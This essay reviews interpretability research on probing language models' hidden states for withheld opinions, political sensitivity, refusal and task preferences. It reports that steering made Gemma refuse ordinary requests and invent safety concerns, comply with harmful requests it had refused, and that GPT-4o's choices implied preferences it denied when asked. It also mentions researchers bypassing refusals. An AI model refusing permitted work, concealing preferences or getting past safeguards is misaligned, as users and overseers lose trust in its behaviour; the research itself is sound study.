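A base model has not been trained to refuse, so it will complete "The average IQ of a lawyer is" with a number. Shrivastava and Holtzman trained probes on the hidden states and answers of the three base models, then applied them unchanged to the hidden states of the corresponding assistants. If assistant training had erased the information or moved it to other directions, the probes should have failed to predict the assistants' answers.

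On many questions, the transferred probes did about as well as probes trained on the assistants. Transfer worked best for countries and was often poor for political leaders and fictional people. In many of the failures, the probe trained on the assistant had also done badly, so there was little to transfer.

The weak results for fictional people are reassuring. A model's training data can't include anything about a person invented for the experiment, so there should be little to decode beyond what a name suggests about sex or origin. A probe that predicted these people's IQs as well as it predicted countries' IQs would be suspect. The political leaders are real, but the list covers 177 countries from 1989 to 2023, and a small model probably encodes little about many of them.

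The successful transfers show that assistant training doesn't always remove what the base model encoded, but not that the assistant holds the judgement. When a base model gives a number for lawyers' dishonesty, it is predicting how a text would continue, and people often write jokes about dishonest lawyers. An assistant could inherit that association without endorsing it. GPT-J's political lean was a similar case.

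Assistant training could also have changed the size of the estimates without affecting the correlation, for instance by halving every figure for dishonesty.

### Choosing between two occupations

To test whether the models use the decoded information, Shrivastava and Holtzman asked them to compare entities, for example to pick which of two countries has more income inequality. They drew 15,000 random pairs from each group and used a Bradley-Terry model to turn the choices into a score for each entity. (Tang and colleagues had fitted the same kind of model to hidden states.) In Gemma 2 9B, the rank correlation between these scores and the probe's predictions exceeded 0.7 for the IQ of people in an occupation and for the percentage who are women. Agreement was higher on average for countries.

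Shrivastava and Holtzman conclude that the models actively use what the probe decodes, but this goes further than the evidence. The two tasks require the same judgement in different forms. A model that puts the average IQ of nurses at 105 and of physicists at 125 will naturally pick the physicists in a comparison, whether it recalled the numbers or made them up. The experimenters also had to get around refusals to obtain both the numbers and the choices, so neither task shows how the models behave in ordinary use. And Gemma 2 9B refused to give the percentage of women for only about one occupation in ten, so it was withholding little on that question.

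The rankings also differ in reliability. With 15,000 pairs, each country appears in about 135 comparisons, each occupation in 32 and each political leader in only 13. Scores based on 13 comparisons are noisy, which would reduce the correlation for political leaders even if the probe had worked equally well on them.

The paper describes a hypothetical case that would make a better test. A user mentions their job and asks what to study at university, and the assistant recommends an easier subject because it associates the job with a low IQ. The request gives the model no reason to refuse, so an experimenter could send it thousands of times with different jobs and check whether the difficulty of the recommended subjects correlates with the probe's scores. If it did, the IQ estimate that the model refuses to give would meet the definition of a withheld opinion.

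### Estimates that the model may never have made

The models gave the numbers used as labels only because the experimenters bypassed their refusals, and may have made the numbers up on the spot. Shrivastava and Holtzman looked for signs of this by training new probes on hidden states from the prompts that had produced the answers. For one of their two sets of answers, the correlation rose by more than 0.1 on nearly every question. They say this may mean the models were confabulating, but later call the improvement surprisingly small and conclude that the answers reveal latent "beliefs".

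I would not put much weight on either reading, because even an improvised number can be predictable from the neutral sentence.

Suppose Gemma has never estimated how dishonest lawyers are, but represents how well they are paid, how long they study and how often people complain about them. When an experimenter extracts a number, the model combines these facts into an answer, and a linear probe can learn to combine them in much the same way.

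If θ₁·h predicts one fact about an entity, f₁, and θ₂·h predicts another, f₂, then

(aθ₁ + bθ₂)·h ≈ a f₁ + b f₂

for any numbers *a* and *b*. A linear probe can therefore predict any weighted sum of facts that linear probes can decode, including sums that nobody has ever worked out. An experimenter could invent an index for countries, such as life expectancy minus twice the murder rate, and train a probe on it. The probe would probably do well, although the model can't have had a view on an index that didn't exist. Its correlation would be a useful baseline for the probes on IQ and dishonesty.

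A probe may match the published result by detecting only a country's wealth. Richer countries tend to have lower infant mortality, longer lives and higher scores in published tables of national IQ. Suppose a model's IQ answers correlate with national wealth at 0.85, and a probe's output correlates with wealth at 0.95. If the answers and the output have nothing else in common, they correlate with each other at 0.95 × 0.85, or about 0.81, which is enough to match the published result.

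Partial correlation tests for this by removing the part of the relationship that a third variable explains. If *p* is the probe's output, *y* the model's answer and *z* wealth, it is

r(p,y|z) = [r(p,y) − r(p,z) r(y,z)] / √[(1 − r(p,z)²)(1 − r(y,z)²)]

In the example, the partial correlation is 0. If the probe's correlation with the IQ answers were 0.90 instead of 0.81, the partial correlation would be about 0.56, and wealth could not be the whole explanation. Shrivastava and Holtzman already had suitable variables for this test, because they asked the same models about infant mortality, life expectancy and the incomes of occupations.

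They also chose the best layer for each question using the same entities they used to calculate the reported correlation. If the evaluation set contained a fifth of the countries, about 44, and 40 layers varied independently, a true correlation of 0.65 would appear as about 0.8 on the best layer, and a true correlation of zero as about 0.3. The real inflation is smaller because neighbouring layers have similar hidden states and the other three groups are much larger than the group of countries. The choice of layer can't explain correlations of 0.8 or 0.9, but it is a good reason to ignore very weak ones.

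### Politically censored questions

Numerical labels at least differ from one refused question to the next. Research on censorship often uses a cruder label, which is whether a question is politically sensitive. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, tested probes of this kind on models from Chinese and American companies. (This is the companion study to *How Alignment Routes* that produced the 128 Chinese-language answers. Frank is the sole author of both preprints.)

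Frank paired each of 24 sensitive prompts with a comparable prompt on a subject that the Communist Party doesn't censor. The sensitive prompts covered Tiananmen, Tibet, Xinjiang, Xi Jinping and the party, Hong Kong, and COVID. Ridge probes trained on the hidden state at the last token classified all 48 prompts correctly in all nine models, at every layer tested.

This does not establish that the models have a dedicated representation of political sensitivity. Frank also trained null probes on Qwen3-8B to distinguish food from technology, science from history, and geography from music, using 16 prompts for each pair. These probes were 100% accurate at all 12 layers tested, and the probes with shuffled labels were equally accurate from the third layer onwards. All these figures are accuracies on the training prompts.

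### Why 48 prompts always separate

To fit 48 prompts exactly, a linear probe on Qwen3-8B has to satisfy 48 equations of the form

w·hᵢ + b = yᵢ

where yᵢ is 1 for a sensitive prompt and −1 for an ordinary one. With 4,096 weights and a constant to adjust, there is a solution for any choice of labels, unless the hidden states happen to line up in some special way.

Thomas Cover worked out the general rule in 1965. If *n* points in *d* dimensions are in general position, which roughly means that no unnecessary coincidences put them on a common line or plane, then the number of labellings that a flat boundary can separate is

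2 × [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d)]

where C(n−1, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from n − 1. When *n* is at most d + 1, this equals 2ⁿ, the total number of labellings. Three points in a plane have eight labellings, and a straight line can separate them all. Four points have sixteen, and a line can separate fourteen. If the points are the corners of a square, the two failures are the labellings that give opposite corners the same label.

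Dividing the formula by 2ⁿ gives the proportion of labellings that are separable, which equals the probability of getting at most *d* heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin. When *d* is 4,096, 48 prompts correspond to only 47 tosses, so every labelling is separable. The proportion falls to a half at 8,194 prompts. By 8,500 it is below one in 2,000, according to the bell-curve approximation in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, a set of university notes. An experimenter would therefore need well over 8,000 prompts before perfect accuracy on the training set meant much.

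Cover's rule assumes general position and puts no limit on the weights, but real hidden states are highly structured and Frank's ridge probe penalises large weights. The test with shuffled labels shows that the problem arises in practice as well as in theory.

### Holding out whole categories

Frank trained the probe on five of the six political categories and tested it on the sixth, repeating this until each category had been the test set. A probe that had memorised the prompts about Tibet and Hong Kong could not classify those about Xinjiang. In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank reports that the political probes kept 91% to 100% accuracy under this test, while probes with shuffled labels fell to chance.

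Each model's accuracy at its best layer ranged from 93.8% for DeepSeek-R1 to 100% for three of the eight models tested. Frank's listed category sizes add up to only 24 prompts, but the reported scores fit categories twice as large, from 4 prompts each for Hong Kong and COVID to 16 for Tiananmen. If the categories are that large, the differences between models are small, since DeepSeek-R1 got three or four of 48 prompts wrong and GLM-4-9B got four wrong.

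Frank argues that the 100% score can't be an artefact of the small sample, because then every model would have reached it. This suggests that the test isn't trivial, but not that it is precise. Even with no errors on 48 independent prompts, the true error rate could easily be as high as 6%. GLM-Z1 beat GLM-4-9B by only four prompts, so it is too early to conclude, as Frank does, that training GLM-Z1 to reason sharpened its representation of political sensitivity.

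Reporting the best layer again inflates some results, because Frank chose it after seeing the held-out scores. Frank also gives average accuracy over a fixed band of layers, from 40% to 75% of the way through each model. In six models this average is within 6 percentage points of the best layer's accuracy, but it falls from 94.8% to 78.8% in GLM-4-9B and from 99.0% to 83.3% in Phi-4-mini.

Frank's behavioural tests show that results from a handful of prompts can be unreliable. With 8 prompts per condition, the model Kimi K2 appeared to censor questions about China 88 percentage points more often than matched questions about Western countries. With 32 prompts, the gap was 9 points, and many other apparent effects disappeared.

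Holding out categories also can't remove a confound that all the categories share. All six concern China, and the matched prompts concern other subjects, so a probe that detected only whether a prompt is about China could pass. An experimenter could check this by adding prompts about uncontroversial topics such as pandas, Sichuan cooking and the Great Wall. Frank found that the same keyword gave different scores at layer 16 of Qwen3-8B depending on how the prompt framed it, which is some evidence that the probe isn't just detecting keywords.

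### Sensitivity and stance

The probe's labels separate sensitive prompts from ordinary ones but don't record which side of a dispute the model takes. "What happened at Tiananmen Square?" is labelled sensitive whether the model would condemn the killings, defend them or change the subject, so using these labels doesn't train the probe to distinguish those responses.

The four models gave very different answers in Chinese but had similar held-out accuracies, and the small differences in accuracy did not correspond to their answers. Qwen2.5-7B had the highest accuracy (99.0%) and DeepSeek-R1 the lowest (93.8%), although both produced mostly propaganda.

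The comparison is imperfect because the probe prompts and the answers came from different sets of questions, and the probe prompts were apparently in English. Frank reports that GLM-Z1 gave detailed, historically accurate answers to all 32 sensitive prompts in English but refused questions about Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong in Chinese. Any claim about that model's withheld view would therefore have to specify the language.

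The descriptions of the answers seem fairly reliable. A second person coded all 128 answers, and Frank measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 1.0 for refusals and 0.79 for propaganda but only 0.40 for evasion, so the figure for Phi-4-mini's evasions is the least certain.

To find a stance, an experimenter would need labels that vary within each sensitive topic. The training set could contain statements that defend or condemn the Tiananmen crackdown, with the same balance for Tibet and Xinjiang, and Hong Kong could be held out for testing. Such a probe might detect whether a text supports the government. It would then have the same problem as the politician probes, because a model can recognise support for the government without sharing it.

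### Harmfulness and refusal

A model's activations may encode both that a question is sensitive and that the model will refuse it. These usually occur together, so it is hard to tell which one a probe has detected. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) faced the same problem with harmful requests in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, and used cases where a model accepted a harmful request or refused a harmless one.

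Models sometimes refuse harmless requests because they sound alarming, for instance a question about how to kill the lights in a room. They also accept some harmful ones. In Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B, Zhao and colleagues averaged the hidden states of harmful requests that the model refused and of harmless requests that it accepted. They then checked which average the exceptional cases were closer to, using the score

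s = cos(h, μ(refused harmful)) − cos(h, μ(accepted harmless))

A positive score groups a request with the refused harmful ones. A harmless request that the model refuses should have a negative score if hidden states mainly reflect harmfulness, and a positive score if they mainly reflect refusal.

At the last token of the user's text, the exceptional cases mostly grouped by harmfulness, so the harmless request about the lights would group with other harmless requests. Chat software adds a few formatting tokens after the user's text to mark the start of the assistant's reply. At the last of these tokens, the exceptional cases grouped by whether the model refused. In Llama 2, this grouping by refusal appeared only in the later layers.

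The harmless requests that models refused came from a test set designed to provoke mistaken refusals, while the ones they accepted came from a general collection of instructions. Measured at the end of the user's text, both sets fell into the same group, even though the first contained alarming vocabulary. The grouping is therefore less likely to reflect the style of a dataset. However, the scores are averages, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the groups may overlap and that zero may not be the best threshold.

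They also computed a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second, each as a difference of means. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1. For comparison, the average similarity with the refusal direction was 0.57 for the hidden states of refused requests and −0.14 for those of accepted requests.

Steering harmless requests along either direction caused refusals. In Llama 3, the refusal rate reached 94% with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction. The harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect in the other two models. Since both directions can produce refusals, this test alone couldn't show that they represent different things.

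Zhao and colleagues therefore devised a task in which the two directions should have opposite effects. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, the right answer is "No", which is also a typical way to begin a refusal. Adding the harmfulness direction made the model switch to "Certainly", as if it judged the request harmful. Adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No".

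The experiment is good evidence that a model can represent its assessment of a request separately from whether it will refuse. But the experiment concerns harmful requests, and political neutrality may work differently. A model that declines to choose between rent caps and vouchers may not represent the question as harmful.

Frank's probes used the last token of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found that refusal dominates. But refusal can't fully explain the probes' accuracy, because the reviewers found no refusals among the Chinese answers from Qwen2.5-7B, DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4-mini. The topic is the more likely explanation.

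### Training a probe on declined and answered questions

An experimenter looking for withheld opinions might collect 500 questions that a model declines, such as whether to cap rents, and 500 that it answers, such as how to cook rice. A probe trained to separate the two groups would probably do very well, even on held-out topics, but it would reveal nothing about the model's opinions.

To see why, suppose that each hidden state is a sum of three parts,

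h = r·u + t·v + s·x

where *u*, *v* and *x* are the directions for refusal, political sensitivity and stance. The number *r* measures how strongly the model is about to refuse, *t* how sensitive the topic is, and *s* is 1 if the model favours "yes" and −1 if it favours "no". The difference of means between declined (D) and answered (A) questions is

w = (r̄_D − r̄_A)u + (t̄_D − t̄_A)v + (s̄_D − s̄_A)x

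where a bar marks an average over the group. The first two differences are large, because the declined questions are the ones that the model refuses and they concern sensitive topics.

The third difference is likely to be close to zero, even if the model has a strong opinion on every question it declines. A model that favours rent caps has a stance of 1 on "Should the city cap rents?" and −1 on "Should the city leave rents uncapped?" If the experimenter includes both wordings of every question, the stances cancel exactly. A logistic probe wouldn't learn the stance direction either, because knowing that the model favours "yes" doesn't help predict whether it will decline.

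Without balanced wording, the stances might not cancel. If most of the declined questions proposed policies that the model favours, *w* would include some of the stance direction but much more of the refusal and sensitivity directions. A high score on a new question would then usually mean that the model was about to decline it.

To solve this problem, the experimenter needs labels that differ among the declined questions. Holding out categories isn't enough, because a refusal on immigration may look much like a refusal on rents. Control tasks don't help either, since the probe has found a real and general pattern. Shrivastava and Holtzman had labels that differed because their models gave different numbers for different occupations. For rent caps, the labels could come from the model's choices between policies when it isn't asked for an opinion.

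Reading the hidden state at the end of the user's text instead of after the formatting tokens should also reduce the influence of refusal, if the result for harmful requests also holds for political questions. The experimenter can then test the probe on both wordings of new political questions, including some the model answers and some it declines. A probe that measures stance should give the two wordings opposite scores and be no better than chance at predicting which questions the model declines.

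## Probes for what a model prefers

A model that refuses to state whether it favours rent caps may still pick one of two options when a prompt requires a choice. Since withheld opinions provide no labels, researchers can use these choices as labels instead and train a probe to predict them from hidden states. The probe would be most useful on questions where the model refuses even to choose.

### From choices to utilities

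In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave models pairs of short descriptions, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They asked the model which state of the world it would prefer and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They repeated each prompt, usually ten times, and swapped the order of the options because the order can affect the answer.

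From these choices they estimated a utility for each outcome, a number that summarises how strongly the model favours it. In their version, which goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, each outcome *o* has an average utility μ(o) and a variance σ²(o). The probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] )

where Φ is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of a point. If the averages are 1.2 and 0.4 and both variances are 0.5, the fraction is 0.8 and the probability is about 0.79. The Bradley-Terry model that Tang and colleagues fitted to hidden states works in much the same way, but it uses a slightly different curve and has no variances.

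Only the differences between utilities are meaningful, as with Bradley-Terry scores, so utilities can show that a model prefers rent caps to vouchers but not whether it approves of either.

The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about repeatedly. Mazeika and colleagues started with a random selection of pairs, then concentrated on those whose estimated utilities were close and whose outcomes had appeared in few comparisons. They favored close utilities because a choice between outcomes with very different utilities would reveal little about either one.

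Utilities fit a model's choices well only if those choices are coherent. If a model preferred caps to vouchers, vouchers to new building, and new building to caps, no set of utilities could reproduce its choices. In the largest of the 23 models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples contained such a cycle.

Utilities can also reveal something that direct answers don't. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, although Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny such a preference when asked outright. (Whether answers to "A or B" questions predict what a model does in other situations is a separate issue.)

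### Predicting utilities from hidden states

Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict the mean and variance of each outcome's utility from a model's hidden states when it was given that outcome alone. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as accurately as the fitted utilities did. But as with Tang and colleagues' harmless pairs, a probe could often succeed just by detecting what people usually consider good.

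Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) studied such probes in more depth in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They gave Google's Gemma-3-27B and Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-122B pairs of tasks instead of states of the world. The model completed whichever task it chose, so the labels came from what it did rather than what it said it would like.

The 6,000 tasks included real user requests, competition mathematics and harmful requests. Gilg and colleagues trained a ridge probe on 4,000 of them, used 1,000 to set the penalty on large weights, and kept 1,000 for testing. They took the hidden states from prompts containing a single task, at or just after the token that ends the user's message.

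Using single tasks avoids a confound, because the hidden state at the end of a prompt with two tasks can encode "pick the second one" as well as a preference for a particular task. Gilg and colleagues showed this by copying Gemma's hidden states from the end of one prompt into the same position in another that had the same tasks in the opposite order. This reversed the choice in about 84% of sampled cases. When the second prompt contained two unrelated tasks, the copied states still changed the choice in about 31% of cases.

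The table gives the correlation between the probe's predictions and the utilities. For the last column, each of 14 topics was left out of training in turn, and the probe was tested on the omitted topic.

| Model | New tasks | New topics |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.867 | 0.834 |
| Qwen-3.5-122B | 0.943 | 0.872 |

These are strong results, but the accuracies reported for preference probes can fall when checked more closely. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, tried to predict which of two replies a person had preferred. The first version of the paper reported 84.5% accuracy for a linear probe and 95.2% for a nonlinear one. Kirin then remeasured both on the same model and data and got about 61% and 65%. Kirin warns that testing on pairs can overstate a probe's accuracy in ways that standard checks miss.

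### Descriptive and evaluative features

If a model likes mathematics, a probe could predict many of its choices by detecting whether a task is mathematical, which describes the task but doesn't evaluate it. Gilg and colleagues call a representation evaluative if it encodes how favourable something is to the model in its current context. For example, representing ice cream as cold is descriptive, while representing it as good is evaluative.

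Leaving out whole topics deals with the mathematics example, but not with properties that tasks on any topic have, such as length, difficulty and clarity of wording.

Gilg and colleagues therefore trained a linear probe for comparison, which predicted the same utilities from the output of Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a text encoder that turns a passage into a vector representing its content. The probes on Gemma's and Qwen's own hidden states predicted the utilities better, and their advantage was larger on new topics.

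So the hidden states contain information about the models' choices that a linear probe can't get from the encoder. That information could still just describe the tasks, since a much larger model may represent them in more detail than the encoder does. An experimenter could test this by predicting Gemma's utilities from Qwen's hidden states, using tasks on which the two models choose differently. If Qwen's hidden states worked as well as Gemma's own, the probe would probably be using a good description of the task.

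### The same tasks under an evil persona

Another way to separate description from evaluation is to keep the tasks the same and change the persona. Gilg and colleagues paired 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics. After each request, they inserted a reply that fulfilled it, as if the model had written it, and recorded the probe's score at the end of the reply.

In Gemma's default role, the harmful exchanges scored 4.52 lower than the harmless ones on average. When the prompt told Gemma that it was Damien Kross, a man who takes pleasure in cruelty, the harmful exchanges scored 1.15 higher than the harmless ones. On the same conversations, the encoder probe's difference stayed negative, at −3.23 in the default role and −1.01 under the evil persona.

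This is evidence that Gemma's probe responds to more than the harmfulness of the request, but it is weaker than it looks. The encoder's score moved by 2.22, about two-fifths as much as Gemma's (5.67), so a description of the conversation could produce part of the change. The gap also changed sign in only one of four cases. When Gilg and colleagues used Qwen, or read Gemma's score at the end of the user's request, the gap shrank towards zero but did not reverse, and the encoder's gap did the same.

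The encoder's score did reverse in a different test, in which the persona prompt contained an instruction to lie and the probe had to separate true from false statements. Gilg and colleagues cite this to show that the encoder is a serious baseline. It also means that a system that makes no choices can produce a reversal.

Smaller changes to the prompt gave more consistent results. Gilg and colleagues wrote ten-sentence biographies and changed one sentence, for example from being fascinated by TED talks on AI to finding them painfully dull. Of 50 tasks, the one related to the edited sentence had the largest change in probe score in 36 of 40 comparisons for Gemma and 26 of 28 for Qwen. Matching words can't explain this, because both versions mention the talks, so the score depends on whether the biography describes them favourably.

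They also measured Gemma's utilities under six personas and applied the probe trained in the default role. The evil persona's utilities had a correlation of −0.146 with the default ones but 0.243 with the probe's predictions. The probe therefore reflected more than the default assistant's preferences, though its predictions accounted for only about 6% of the variation in the evil persona's utilities.

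A probe's predictions are also biased toward the preferences of the persona it was trained on. When Gilg and colleagues trained a probe on one of the six personas and applied it while Gemma was playing another, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.67 with the training persona's preferences, but only 0.43 with those of the persona Gemma was playing.

Gilg and colleagues tested whether probes trained on different personas lean towards the preferences of the default assistant. The probes' predictions leaned slightly more towards a mathematician persona than towards the assistant. Some people think of personas as masks worn by a single underlying agent, in which case the probes might all lean towards that agent's preferences. A linear probe could miss a more complicated common core, but these results don't support the idea that a model has a true opinion beneath every role.

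### Steering choices

To test whether the direction affects choices, Gilg and colleagues added it to the hidden states of one task's tokens and subtracted it from those of the other. They did this at layer 23 of Gemma, with a strength of up to 6% of the typical length of a hidden state. The probability that the model chose the task with the added direction was about 0.99, and it fell to about 0.01 when they reversed the signs. A random direction of the same size had no effect. Changing the hidden states for only one of the two tasks shifted the probability about half as much.

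The steering also affected refusals. At a strength of 5%, Gemma complied with 65% of a set of harmful requests that it had always refused before. Steering with the opposite sign made it refuse some ordinary requests and invent safety concerns to justify the refusals. When asked to rate its willingness to do a task from 1 to 10, it gave answers ranging from 0 to 12, depending on the steering.

The probe's direction depends more on preferences among ordinary tasks than on the difference between harmful and harmless ones. This is evidence against the possibility, raised by the results above, that the probe mostly measures the push towards refusal. When Gilg and colleagues removed BailBench, their main source of harmful requests, and retrained the probe, the new direction had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the old one. Removing Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, reduced the similarity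 to 0.71.

### Preference or compliance

The evil persona's prompt tells the model what to like, so the direction might encode compliance with the prompt instead of a preference. Gilg and colleagues give several reasons to doubt this. They trained the probe without any persona prompt, and it also worked to some extent on versions of Llama 3.1 8B whose personas came from further training. In another experiment, the prompt said that the model loved mathematics but found cheese tedious, and the task was a mathematics problem about cheese. The prompt didn't specify how to weigh the two, yet changes in the probe's score correlated at 0.88 with changes in the model's choices.

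Their main argument comes from steering. If the direction increased compliance with the persona prompt, adding it should always push the Damien Kross persona towards the harmful task. Instead, the persona chose whichever task they boosted with it, including helpful ones.

This argument counts against the explanation that the direction increases compliance in general, but not against the explanation that it marks a particular task as suitable for the current character. Adding such a direction to a helpful task's tokens would make the model treat that task as the suitable one and choose it, even when playing Kross. Gilg and colleagues accept that they haven't ruled out every explanation based on instruction following or on how much a task stands out in its context.

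The difference between preferring a task and finding it suitable may hardly matter for choices between tasks, because both are dispositions of the model in a role. It matters much more for politics, where developers train assistants to treat a balanced answer as the suitable one. An even-handed essay on housing would score highest along a suitability direction. Pro-cap and pro-voucher essays might score equally, even if the model consistently gives pro-cap essays better marks.

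### Political statements

Gilg and colleagues also applied the probe to politics in an appendix. They turned survey questions from Santurkar and colleagues' OpinionQA into first-person statements that Democrats or Republicans would make. They placed these statements in the model's turn and compared the probe's scores under prompts that told the model to be a progressive Democrat or a conservative Republican.

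In Qwen, changing the party in the prompt reversed which side's statements scored higher. In Gemma, the gap between the two sides was large under the Democrat prompt and almost zero under the Republican prompt. This may be because the probe carried over some of the default assistant's preferences, as it did with the other personas. Gemma may also be less convincing as a Republican.

The probe can thus detect which side the model has been told to take, at least in Qwen. This does not establish which side the model favours when it has not been told to take one. In the default role, the text encoder separated the two parties' statements about as well as the preference probe did, so the content of the statements is enough to explain the probe's result.

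Utilities measure preferences more directly. Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between 150 proposals for American policy, such as abolishing the federal death penalty, and compared the resulting utilities with those of politicians simulated by Llama 3.3 70B. Most of the models clustered together, which Mazeika and colleagues consider consistent with earlier reports of left-leaning answers. An experimenter could train a probe on such utilities, excluding housing policy, and then test it on caps and vouchers with the model in its default role. If the model will choose between them, its choices reveal the preference and the probe adds little. If it declines, the experimenter has only the probe's reading and can check it only against other behaviour, such as the marks the model gives essays.

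### Where the preference direction fails

On Qwen, the probe predicted utilities better than on Gemma, but steering with it had almost no effect. The largest swing in the probability of a choice was 0.06, compared with 0.94 on Gemma, and much stronger steering at the probe's best layer didn't help. The Qwen steering test was a pilot with only ten pairs of tasks. Qwen-3.5-122B is also a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its sub-networks, and Gilg and colleagues note that steering tends to work less well on such models. Even so, only the Gemma results support the claim that the direction controls choices.

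Gilg and colleagues also fine-tuned a sadistic persona into Qwen's weights. The probe trained on the default assistant had a correlation of −0.10 with the sadist's utilities, and the probe trained on the sadist had a correlation of 0.05 with the assistant's. Each worked well on the persona it was trained on, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.71. Because the sadist's preferences by topic were roughly the reverse of the assistant's, −0.10 may still be better than the baseline of assuming that the sadist shares the assistant's preferences, but a correlation that weak is useless in practice. The probe did better on the Llama personas, where it beat this baseline for all eleven characters. The failure on Qwen suggests that a probe trained on one version of a model may not work on the next.

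The direction isn't unique either. When Gilg and colleagues removed it from Gemma's hidden states and trained a new probe on what remained, the new probe predicted utilities for familiar topics almost as well. They repeated this several times with similar results. But on new topics, performance collapsed after the first removal, so the later directions seem to rely on features of particular topics. Across personas, the second direction was nearly as good as the first, with a median correlation of 0.55 compared with 0.58.

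Removing the first direction while Gemma was choosing left 98% to 99% of its choices unchanged. Gilg and colleagues suggest that the model has enough other directions to choose without it. This result is hard to interpret because removing a random direction, as a control, changed up to a quarter of the choices. Gemma's hidden states have 5,376 coordinates, so a random direction contains on average 1/5,376 of a hidden state's squared length, and removing it should make very little difference. Until someone explains the control result, we can't learn much from the experiment about how much Gemma relies on the preference direction.

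### One axis for "good" and "true"

The preference probe also separates true statements from false ones, although Gilg and colleagues trained it only on choices between tasks. For statements within the models' knowledge, the average scores of true and false statements were about 1.9 standard deviations apart in Gemma and 1.27 in Qwen. A high score might therefore reflect the model's judgment that a statement is true rather than a preference for what the statement recommends.

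In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) asked Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct whether it supported or opposed statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option." They chose the statements so that the model supported about half of them. They then used PCA to find the direction along which the model's hidden states varied most. At layer 28 of 48, this direction accounted for 26.3% of the variation, and scores along it had a correlation of 0.892 with the model's answers.

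Lu and colleagues found a second direction from words that the model classified as positive or negative, and a third from statements about the alphabet that it classified as right or wrong. Scores along the first and second directions had a correlation of 0.964 on the words, and scores along the first and third had a correlation of 0.995 on the alphabet statements. They call the common direction the Valence-Assent Axis, where valence means how good something is and assent means agreeing that a claim is true.

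Two directions can differ substantially even if their scores have a correlation of 0.995. Suppose hidden states have two uncorrelated coordinates, and the standard deviation of the first is ten times as large as that of the second. The directions (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 45 degrees apart, but their scores have a correlation of 10/√101, or about 0.995. The correlation shows only that two directions rank these particular statements in nearly the same way. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the axis isn't identical to the directions for the separate tasks.

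The axis could also encode an upcoming "yes", because the hidden states came from the last token before the answer. Lu and colleagues partly addressed this by varying the answer format. They found similar directions when the model answered "A" or "B" and when it gave a rating from 0 to 9, so the axis isn't tied to a particular answer token. It could still represent agreement in general. In smaller models, the axis matched the model's own answers better than the correct ones, which fits "assent" better than "truth".

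A model that favours rent caps might still agree, as a matter of fact, with the statement "Rent caps discourage new building." Its score on this axis would then be high, although the statement is an argument against caps. "The city should cap rents" is a judgment about the policy, but the model could agree with it because it approves of the policy or because it has learned that people expect this answer. An experimenter would need to measure the effect of assent with factual statements on both sides before interpreting scores for the policies.

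Steering along the axis changed the model's arguments as well as its answers. When asked whether toads are frogs, the model stressed the differences between them if steered towards "no" and cited their biological classification if steered towards "yes". It also defended false claims, for instance justifying placing "ice" before "house" by saying that *i* comes before *h*. Lu and colleagues found similar effects in all eight models they tested.

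### Directions that change during a conversation

Even if a probe measures approval in a short prompt, its scores may mean something else twenty messages later. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained logistic probes on Gemma 3 27B to separate correct from incorrect answers to yes-no questions. The hidden states came from the answer token, so they could score both "Yes" and "No" whatever the model would have said. They summarised the results with

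margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

where φ is the probe's score, *a⁺* is the correct answer to question *q*, *a⁻* is the incorrect one, and the sum runs over the questions. A negative margin means that incorrect answers score higher.

When a user told the model that it was "opposite day" and the conversation included a few reversed answers, the margin became negative. A probe for ethical judgements also reversed. Lampinen and colleagues suspected that these probes had learned which answer was appropriate, so they added opposite-day examples to the training data to find a direction that would not reverse under the same conditions.

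The new direction also reversed in other conversations. In one, the model discussed whether it was conscious, and in another it made claims about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. The margin became negative for questions on those subjects but stayed roughly the same for general science questions. Gemma's accuracy also fell from 77.8% to 0% on the chakra questions, but only from 99% to 95% on general questions.

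Lampinen and colleagues inserted these conversations as if Gemma had written them, but a conversation that Gemma did take part in had a similar effect. In another script, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the probe's readings flipped back and forth as the speaker changed. Stories on similar themes had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the representations adapt to the role the model is playing, while its underlying knowledge probably stays the same.

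The effect of steering can also reverse. A direction that pushed Gemma towards answering "yes" to the chakra questions in an empty conversation pushed it towards "no" after the long conversation. On the consciousness questions, the effect was about the same in both contexts. CCS readings also tended to reverse on questions about the subject of the conversation, and often did worse than chance even on general questions.

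Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations, mainly on one family of models, and a smaller 4-billion-parameter Gemma model showed little change. They studied factuality and ethics, not task preferences, but the preference probe's scores also changed with the persona, so there is no obvious reason to expect those scores to be more stable. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's utilities barely changed after long passages of software engineering text. This fits the finding that general questions are mostly unaffected, since code is unrelated to the outcomes they asked about.

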